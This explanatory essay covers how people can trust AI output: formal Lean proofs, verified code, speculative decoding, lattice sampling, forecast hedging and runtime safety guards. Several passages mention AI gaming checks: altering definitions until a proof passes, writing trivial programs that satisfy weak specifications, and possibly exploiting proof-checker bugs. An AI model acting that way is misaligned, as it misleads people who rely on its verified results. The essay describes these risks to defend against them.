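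Even a perfect assay confirms only what it measures. A molecule that blocks an enzyme in a tube may never reach that enzyme in a patient, because the gut may not absorb it or the liver may break it down. The drug may also damage the heart, or the enzyme may have little to do with the disease. Each of these possibilities needs its own test, and a randomised trial is needed to find out whether the drug helps patients on average.

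## Proofs and programs checked by machine

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. The proof is a certificate, and it can run to millions of lines, so a computer has to read it. Ramos and colleagues used a proof assistant called Isabelle to check the Jacobian counterexample. Mathematicians mostly use another, Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

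Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At the pace of the Kepler project, people would have needed about 520 work-years to write that many lines. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because AI proofs tend to be longer than necessary. Pruning later cut one AI proof, on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, from 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

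### A theorem in Lean

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with the definitions it needs:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_add_odd (a b : Nat) (ha : IsOdd a) (hb : IsOdd b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k + 1, by omega⟩
```

Nat means the whole numbers from 0 up, and ∃ means "there is". The first two lines define a number as even if it is twice some k, and as odd if it is one more than twice some k. The theorem is that if a and b are odd, a + b is even.

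Everything after "by" is the proof. Since a and b are odd, a = 2j + 1 and b = 2k + 1 for some j and k. The last line gives j + k + 1 as the number whose double is a + b. Then omega, a routine for simple arithmetic, finds the proof that (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2(j + k + 1).

Lean expands these commands into elementary logical steps, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every one. The person, AI or routine that proposed the steps therefore doesn't need to be reliable. For example, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, tries to prove that 3 is odd by offering 2 as the value of k in 3 = 2 × k + 1. Lean rejects this, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

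The kernel also catches slips that expert readers miss. Terence Tao once assumed that n − 3 was positive when he knew only that n was greater than 2, an assumption that fails when n = 3. Lean could not complete the step, and Tao added a footnote to his published paper, according to de Moura.

### What the user still has to trust

Someone who accepts a Lean proof still has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement.

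Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard, including one that allows picking an element from any collection that is not empty. But anyone can add another axiom, even a false one such as 2 + 2 = 5. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on the rest first, but a theorem that depends on a "sorry" is unproved.

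A wrong definition is harder to catch. Suppose the definition of an even number read "n = k for some k" instead of "n = 2k for some k". Every number would then be even, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of a theorem that no longer has its intended meaning.

The statement can be wrong even if every definition is right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

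That mistake is harmless in one respect, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone added the conditions that a, b and c are positive and that a + b + c = 0, no numbers would satisfy them, so the theorem would be trivially true and an AI could prove it in a few lines.

In advanced mathematics, even reading the statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof uses a library of AI-written code, about 5,600 lines of which contain definitions that the statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

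He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if any mistakes are accidental, because a random slip in a definition would usually make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. The proof is weaker evidence if the same AI writes both the definitions and the proof, because an AI that gets stuck may change a definition until the proof works. Until someone reads the 5,600 lines, relying on this theorem is a limited trust use.

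### OpenAI's results in August and October 2026

Willison (2026) reported on 1 August that OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. Nobody had made progress on the main question in each for at least a decade. An internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved them for less than $2,000 each.

Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. That number matters for judging how capable the model is, but not for judging the ten proofs, because a kernel without bugs rejects every wrong proof, however many the AI tries. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten main files contain no placeholders and no added axioms. The post also notes that a person still has to confirm that each Lean statement is the conjecture named in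 the title.

On 6 October, OpenAI released far more results with less checking. It posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, according to Xena.

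OpenAI had warned readers about this. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company had formalised "many of the proofs" and would add others later. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a further warning from the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Three papers without Lean code were withdrawn and none with it were, but all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would have been in this group more often than not. The count is therefore very weak evidence that Lean helps. A much better reason to expect fewer errors with Lean is that its kernel rejects a proof with a sign error in it, unless the kernel has a bug.

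Without a machine check, confidence in a proof depends on who has read it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians analysed it. In October, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he suspected readers would find more errors in the new papers too.

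A paper can come with Lean code and still have no formal proof of its main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't even state the main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader could easily assume so from a "Lean" label next to a title.

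OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting some statements and repairing some proofs. A statement in a paper can be wrong even if its Lean proof is correct, because the kernel checks the proof only against the Lean version of the statement.

### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no placeholders, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that cannot be true. Every statement follows from False, so anyone could have used the bug to "prove" anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem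 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A second checker, nanoda, would have caught this proof, because it is a separate kernel written in another programming language and did not have the same bug. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers at once, and Kumar demonstrated this with a bug in nanoda that its developers had just fixed.

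Patrick Hulin had found another bug a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the September release fixed three more that adversarial testing with AI had found that summer (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). A hostile AI could search for such bugs, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

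Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by building a checker that comes with its own proof. Claude wrote both the checker, called con-leche, and the proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, as long as ordinary set theory is. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into machine code. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect versions written in two languages, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a separate tool to prove that the two versions follow the same method.

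This is still circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and a bug in that kernel could have let a wrong proof through. But for a false theorem to pass now, the kernel would have to have accepted a wrong soundness proof without anyone noticing, and con-leche would need a flaw that the false theorem's proof also exploits. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

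### Accepting an AI's formal proof

Someone who receives a formal proof from an AI can check it as follows:

1. Read the statement and every definition it depends on, or ask an expert to do so. Ideally, a person writes both in a separate file before the AI starts.
2. List the axioms behind the theorem, using Lean's command for this, and reject the proof if there are any besides the three standard ones.
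3. Rebuild the whole proof on a clean machine, inside a sandbox that keeps the code away from other files.
4. Confirm that the finished proof proves exactly the statement in the separate file.
5. Run at least one independent kernel.

gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, offers a template that keeps the theorem statements in their own folder and uses two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, for the fourth step. The same developer keeps a public registry of AI-written proofs where experts can sign off on the statements. Since October 2026, a single Lean command, "lake check --paranoid", has run the official kernel and four others inside a sandbox.

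Each checking step catches different flaws. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compile. One is legitimate, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one classifies 1 as prime.

| Trick | Files | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Only a person who reads them |
| An added axiom or a placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms |
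| A command that skips the kernel | 1 | Running the proof through a kernel again |

The misleading definitions also passed a second kernel. Extra kernels protect against bugs, but they all check the same statement, so they can't replace the reader in the first step.

Rebuilding a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the result until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He was therefore checking the company's work on its own equipment. He could have made the check stricter by renting a similar machine elsewhere.

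### Programs that come with proofs

Programmers can use the same tools to prove that code does what it should. They need a specification and a proof that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. The AI can write a routine that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is short and the kernel accepts it. The table shows what happens to the input 3, 1, 3 as she tightens the specification.

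| Specification | A bad program that meets it | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| It is also as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and has the same values as the input | Remove duplicates, then sort | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and has each value exactly as often as the input | None | 1, 3, 3 |

Only one list satisfies the last specification for any given input, so every program that meets it returns the right answer.

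A simple way to sort a list of numbers is to take them one at a time and insert each into a second list, just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The second list starts empty, so it is in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, because everything before the new number is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. Each insertion also adds exactly one copy of one number. When the input runs out, the second list is therefore in order and contains every value as often as the input did. This argument covers lists of any length, and Lean can check it.

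Even the last specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program could try every possible order until it finds the right one, and for 20 different numbers it might have to try 2.4 billion billion orders. If the programmer is sorting customers by surname rather than sorting plain numbers, the specification also doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first. Before asking for a proof, she can check whether the specification rejects a few wrong outputs, such as the empty list.

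Con-leche's specification has the same kind of gap, because it requires soundness but not completeness. Con-leche accepts Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and checks all of it in about 100 seconds, which shows that it is useful.

### How far verified code has come

AI's success at writing verified code depends heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications for which AI models had to write both code and proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which finds much of the proof automatically, compared with 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results predate the huge Lean proofs of 2026, so today's models would very likely do better.

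The specifications in these tests came from people or existing datasets, so a high score is only weak evidence that an AI can work out what the user wants and state it correctly.

Amazon's cloud division uses Lean for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. According to de Moura's slides from May 2026, engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean that is about a tenth the size of the Rust production code. Every night, they compare the two on about 100 million random tests. The Lean proofs are about the model, and the tests check whether the production code behaves the same way.

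If a night's tests reveal no difference, the two probably disagree on fewer than 3 in 100 million requests of the kind tested. This is very strong evidence for ordinary use, but an attacker would look for unusual requests that random tests rarely produce. A proof about the production code itself can cover those requests too. Jonathan Protzenko of Google wrote such a proof in 2026 for one operation in a program that decodes JPEG XL images. He translated the Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and proved that the operation never reads outside the memory it is meant to use.

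### Can people specify what they want?

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification common, mainly by cutting its cost. The 2009 verification of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 work-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Few companies could justify that expense. He argues that AI could write the proofs for far less, and that it wouldn't matter if the AI made things up, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. He also expects demand for verification to grow, since people can't carefully read all the code that AI now writes.

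De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this objection much earlier, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that people start with informal wishes and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal, and no proof can cover it. They also expected proofs about programs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them. Kernels have solved the second problem, because they can check 13 million lines, but the first remains. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the specification.

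An experiment from October 2026 shows how much of an ordinary program a specification can capture. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. Its developer asked whether such an app could be correct by construction, and answered "Partly". Each time he builds the app, Lean checks the few properties he proved. For everything else, "correct" means that the site passes two existing test suites, one of which clicks through the pages in a real browser.

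A partial specification can be worth proving even when a full one is out of reach. The sceptics are probably right that nobody will fully specify a website, let alone a good spam filter, because people disagree about which messages are spam. But an email company doesn't need to define spam to prove that its filter never deletes a message or sends one to the wrong account. The quality of the filter's decisions will still depend on the AI. Protzenko's proof is also partial. It rules out a mistake that attackers often exploit, but guarantees nothing about how the picture looks. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, programmers will have little reason to leave them out.

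### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proof to AI systems that act outside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a general plan with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If the world is too uncertain for a definite answer, the verifier can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro had made the bolder argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control very powerful AI.

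For example, suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. In the world model, the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds and then slow the robot by at least 4 metres per second every second. The robot travels at most 0.2 metres before the brakes respond and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres afterwards. Engineers can therefore prove that it stops within 0.7 metres, whatever the AI was trying to do.

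If oil spilled on the floor makes the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed a dry floor.

Andrew Dickson builds on this weakness in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that they apply to the world only as far as the model and the measurements fed into it are accurate. Engineers can measure brakes, but one proposal was to prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything dangerous, which would require a model that predicts what any given sequence does in a human body. Nobody has such a model or is close to building one.

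Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be perfect, because it can include a wide margin for bad floors or allow for several competing theories of how the world works. That helps only with the uncertainty people have thought of. The probability that the verifier proves still depends on the model, and evidence that the model fits the world has to come from measurement and testing. For very rare accidents, testing again takes millions of trials.

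AI could also write the world model, but then someone has to check it. Mathematicians have not yet checked the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the finite simple groups, even though those definitions are exact and never change. A model of a hospital or a city would be far longer, and a wrong line in it would not make any theorem fail. The warehouse robot's model is just two numbers about the brakes, which an engineer can measure in an afternoon.

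## Letting a trusted method overrule the AI

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the AI that steers a robot if they can measure the robot's brakes and a simple controller can take over in time. This arrangement, in which the AI proposes and a trusted method decides, also works for generating text, simulating physics and deciding when to spend money. The guarantee can be the same output that the trusted method would have given alone, a limit on how much money a bad forecast can cost, or safety under stated conditions.

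### Speculative decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A large model is slow because each token takes a complete run. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single run. A rule for accepting or rejecting the guesses gives every token the same probability it would have if the large model had written the text alone.

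Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no". The large model gives these probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model 0.4 and 0.6. The rule works as follows:

1. If the large model gives the proposed token at least as high a probability as the draft model does, keep it.
2. Otherwise, keep it with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the draft model's.
3. After a rejection, draw a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, in proportion to how far each falls short.

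The rule therefore always keeps "yes" and keeps "no" half the time (0.3/0.6). Only "yes" falls short, so every replacement is "yes". Over 1,000 tokens, the expected results are:

| Draft model's proposal | Times proposed | Kept | Replaced by "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| "no" | 600 | 300 | 300 |

This makes 700 "yes" and 300 "no", exactly the large model's 0.7 and 0.3.

The rule works for any draft model. For any given token, let p be the large model's probability, q the draft model's, and m the smaller of the two. The draft model proposes the token and the rule keeps it with probability m, which leaves a shortfall of p − m. Rejections happen exactly as often as the shortfalls of all the tokens add up to, so the replacements fill each one:

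*probability of the token = m + (p − m) = p*

Even if the draft model always proposed "no", the rule would keep 30% of its proposals and replace 70% with "yes".

A bad draft model wastes computing instead. In the example, the rule keeps 70% of the proposals. If that rate holds and the draft model guesses three tokens at a time, each run of the large model yields an average of (1 − 0.7⁴)/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.5 tokens, instead of one. The large model does about 58% more arithmetic per token, because it also evaluates guesses that the rule discards. If every guess is wrong, each run yields one token for four times the arithmetic. Drafting also adds time. If each guess takes 5% as long as a run of the large model, three wrong guesses make each token take 15% longer.

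The method therefore suits computers with spare processing capacity. Such capacity is common because computers running large models often spend more time moving data than calculating. Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on English-to-German translation by T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The table shows the results when T5-XXL always chose its most likely token.

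| Size of the draft model | Share of guesses accepted | Speed compared with T5-XXL alone |
|---|---|---|
| 77 million parameters | 75% | 3.4 times |
| 250 million | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 800 million | 82% | 1.7 times |

The most accurate draft model helped least, because it was also the slowest. Even a simple table that guesses each token from the previous one had about 20% of its guesses accepted, enough for a calculated speed-up of 1.25 times. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) later compared several drafting methods and measured speed-ups of about 1.1 to 2.8 times for the model Vicuna-33B.

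Speculative decoding guarantees only agreement with the large model. If the large model answers 10% of questions wrongly, so will the two models together. This is a zero trust use of the draft model, but the user has to trust the large model as much as before.

### AI proposals in physics

Physicists use a similar rule in lattice QCD, which calculates the properties of particles such as protons from the theory of the strong nuclear force. They represent space and time as a grid, generate random configurations of the force field on it, and average over them. Each configuration must appear with the probability the theory gives it. Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine learning for lattice QCD* that because the calculation starts from first principles, physicists can't accept an AI shortcut that introduces an uncontrolled error.

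The usual method turns each configuration into the next by a limited change, which it accepts or rejects. On fine grids, the configurations stay similar for a long time, so physicists need a great many steps. Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019), in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*, instead had a neural network propose a completely new configuration at each step. If p is the probability the theory gives a configuration and q the probability that the AI proposes it, the chance of accepting a proposal is:

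*min(1, [p(new) / q(new)] ÷ [p(old) / q(old)])*

This favours configurations that the AI proposes too rarely. After a rejection, the old configuration counts again.

In speculative decoding, the large model gives the probability of every possible token, so the rule can draw a correct replacement for a rejected token at once. The physicists' rule can't do this, because nobody can list every configuration of a field. It can only repeat the previous configuration, so the proportions become right only in the long run.

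Suppose a magnet should point up half the time and down half the time, but the AI proposes "up" 99.9% of the time. If the simulation starts with "up", the AI takes 1,000 steps on average to propose "down", which the rule accepts. The rule then rejects nearly every proposal of "up", so the magnet also stays down for about 1,000 steps. Over a long enough simulation, the magnet spends half its time in each direction. But a simulation of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never reaching "down", and the physicist may then conclude that the magnet always points up.

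She would get no warning from such a run. Albergo and colleagues use the pattern of rejections to measure how well the AI matches the theory, because a poor match eventually produces long series of rejections. But as long as "down" has not appeared, the rule accepts every proposal, as it would from a perfect AI. Even from a run of 100,000 steps, she would learn only about as much about the magnet's direction as from 100 independent observations.

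Physicists can also keep every proposal and weight it by p/q. The effective sample size is the number of independent configurations that would be as useful as the weighted proposals. For this AI, the true effective sample size is about 0.4% of the number of proposals, so 1,000 proposals are as useful as four independent configurations. But if all 1,000 happen to be "up", their weights are equal and the estimate is 100%.

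Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, found this problem in a simple field theory with two such states. On a grid of 16 by 8 points, one network learned only one of the states. It had trained on its own proposals, which rarely included the missing state, so training hardly penalised the omission. Building in the symmetry between the two states solved the problem on this grid but not on a 64 by 8 grid.

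Training on 50 million configurations from a conventional simulation worked on both grids. Someone who already has those configurations can usually measure the answer from them without an AI. The free energy is an exception, because conventional methods calculate it from many separate simulations. Nicoli and colleagues recommend estimating it twice, first from the AI's configurations and then from conventional ones. If the AI covers the wrong states, the first estimate tends to be too high or the second too low, so a gap between them reveals the problem.

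A run of limited length is therefore not a zero trust use, because a bad enough AI can make a wrong answer almost certain. The physicist has to know that the AI proposes every important state often enough. She can check this if she knows what the states are. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) notes that combining several networks guarantees full coverage only if the states are known. She can also alternate AI proposals with conventional steps. A useless AI then wastes about half the steps, but the conventional steps can also get stuck in one state.

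The AI also saves computation overall only if physicists need enough configurations to make up for the computation used to train it. Kanwar and colleagues report that none of the exact machine learning methods was the default in the largest calculations as of late 2025. According to *Ergodic topology sampling toward the continuum with Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (2026), networks that generate whole configurations still can't compete with traditional sampling in the most advanced four-dimensional calculations. That paper combines a network with conventional random updates, and reports that the delay between independent configurations stayed manageable even on very fine grids.

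### Hedging against a bad forecast

Some decisions can't be corrected afterwards because the money is already gone, but the user can still limit the loss by following the AI's forecast only partway.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) shows this with a skier who doesn't know how long her season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10. If she knew its length, she would buy at once for a season of more than ten days and rent for a shorter one.

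Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst, she pays 9 + 10 = 19, which is 1.9 times the lowest possible cost of 10.

Following an AI's forecast completely is risky. If it predicts five days and the season lasts 100, she rents throughout and pays 100 instead of 10. The loss grows with the length of the season, without limit.

Kumar and colleagues' method uses a hedging parameter, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least 10 days, she buys at the start of day 10λ. If it is shorter, she waits until day 10/λ. With λ at 0.5, she buys on day 5 or day 20:

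| Forecast | Actual season | She pays | Best possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 10 days or more | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 days or more | 5 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Under 10 days | 6 days | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Under 10 days | 20 days or more | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The general guarantee is that she pays at most 1 + λ times the best cost if the forecast is correct, and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. Here the limits are 1.5 and 3. The exact worst cases are slightly lower, at 1.4 and 2.9, because she buys at the start of the day and saves that day's rent.

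The loss is bounded but not zero. To gain anything from the forecast, she has to buy before or after day 10, and either choice can be worse than the plan without a forecast. The table shows the worst cases for different values of λ.

| λ | Worst ratio with a correct forecast | Worst ratio with a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 (ignores the forecast) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

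In a clinical trial, researchers can use the patients' outcomes to measure how much weight to give the AI's score, but the skier has to choose λ before she knows whether the forecast is any good. In seasons of 20 days or more, hedging with λ at 0.5 saves her 5 compared with the plan without a forecast if the AI is right, and costs her 10 more if it is wrong. Over many such seasons, she comes out ahead only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, so she has to trust it to expect a gain, though not to limit her loss.

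She can lower the limits by choosing the day of purchase at random according to a suitable formula. If skis cost many times the daily rent and λ is 0.5, the limits become about 1.27 and 2.54 times the best cost, on average over the random choice. Kumar and colleagues' 2018 version gave a slightly lower limit for wrong forecasts, which they later corrected, so someone who relies on a mathematical guarantee also has to trust its proof.

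The same choice arises when a company decides whether to rent computers from a cloud provider or buy its own. Kumar and colleagues also study a computer that has to run many jobs of unknown length. If it shares its time equally among the jobs, the sum of their finishing times is at most twice the best possible. Their method for using forecasts of the jobs' lengths can lower this limit to 1.25 times the best when the forecasts are right, but the limit then rises to 10 times when they are wrong. A company that can't tolerate such delays should give the forecasts less weight or ignore them.

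### A guard that takes over in time

In a machine that can injure people, the trusted method has to act before the harm happens. The Simplex architecture does this with a monitor that switches from the AI to a simple safety controller when danger approaches. Crenshaw (2008) traces the design to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers have to verify the safety controller and the switch but not the main controller, which can be a neural network or, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes, a human pilot.

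The switch must act while the safety controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A car moving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but its state is probably no longer recoverable.

Suppose an AI drives a vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the safety controller simply brakes. The brakes slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second after a delay of half a second. The distance it needs is:

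*speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres*

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 2 metres between checks, so the switch should act at 52 metres. The AI controls the vehicle until then. After that, the vehicle stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle whatever the AI commands, provided the monitor detected the obstacle in time and the AI has not exceeded 20 m/s.

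On a slippery road, where the brakes slow the vehicle by only 2.5 m/s every second, it needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. The guarantee then fails, as the warehouse robot's does on an oily floor. If braking is triggered 50 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle hits it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

The designer could assume the road is always slippery and switch at 90 metres. This is safer, but on a dry road the guard would brake for obstacles that the AI could have comfortably steered around. A guard that measures the road's grip can wait longer on dry roads, but its guarantee depends on the sensor.

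The machine also needs a rule for giving control back after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out that the safety controller in the traditional design stays in charge permanently. They developed a way to retrain the neural network after it has caused a switch and to return control to it. Retraining doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the network.

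Some engineers want to use a safety controller that is too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces proving the controller safe in advance with checks during operation. Before the system carries out the AI's command, it checks that the safety controller has a safe plan for what comes next. If not, it carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations, this kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still rely on a correct model of how the aircraft move.

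Simplex remains the basis of new designs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lets the AI control the machine only if a check during operation passes. It also describes calculating where the machine could go next, fast enough to decide whether to switch to the trusted controller.

Winther and Fredriksen suggest adding AI to existing machines in this way and keeping the old control program as the fallback. If the old program also provided the safety, the engineers have to show that:

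- the monitor notices trouble and hands over control before the machine becomes unsafe
- the old program can keep the machine safe from that point
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail

An AI that shared a computer with the old program could violate the last condition just by using up the memory.

If the machine already has an independent safety system, a bad AI mainly makes the machine unreliable. For example, a chemical plant whose safety system shuts it down three times a day is safe but produces very little. The engineers can add a monitor that returns control to the old program before the safety system has to shut the plant down.

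### What the guard can see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guarded architectures, in which conventional components (the guards) protect people from the AI's mistakes. They consider it infeasible to understand a neural network well enough to rely on it for critical safety. But they warn that a guard is only as good as its information about its surroundings, and that in many settings only AI can provide this information in detail.

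This is easy for a drone that has to stay inside a permitted area. A conventional navigation system can determine the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back inside.

A self-driving car has to recognise people, vehicles and road signs. If the guard uses the same picture of the surroundings as the AI driver, and that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a course that hits her. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 20 m/s to travel 112 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect guard would have had the same problem if it had relied on this software.

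Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. The table shows five of them.

| Design | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| AI without a guard | Not assured |
| A guard that uses the AI's picture of the world | Not assured |
| A guard that uses a picture combined from two different AI systems | Weakly assured |
| A conventional guard that doesn't rely on AI | Assured, if it covers the dangers and people can accept its interventions |
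| A conventional guard, plus one that uses the combined picture | Assured, with fewer abrupt interventions |

Two AI systems together give less protection than you would calculate by multiplying their error rates. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 million. But some scenes are hard for any system. If a tenth of each system's misses come from scenes where both fail, they both miss one pedestrian in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that the mistakes are independent.

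Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic about cars. They argue that radar or laser sensors with simple rules can prevent collisions, and that a cable in the road can keep a car in its lane. Bloomfield and Rushby object to this kind of proposal because cars face dangers other than collisions ahead. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. For ordinary streets, their objection seems decisive at present. The cable is still a good idea because it makes the road easier to perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for a driverless shuttle bus, which wouldn't need sophisticated AI to see where it is going if it had its own track.

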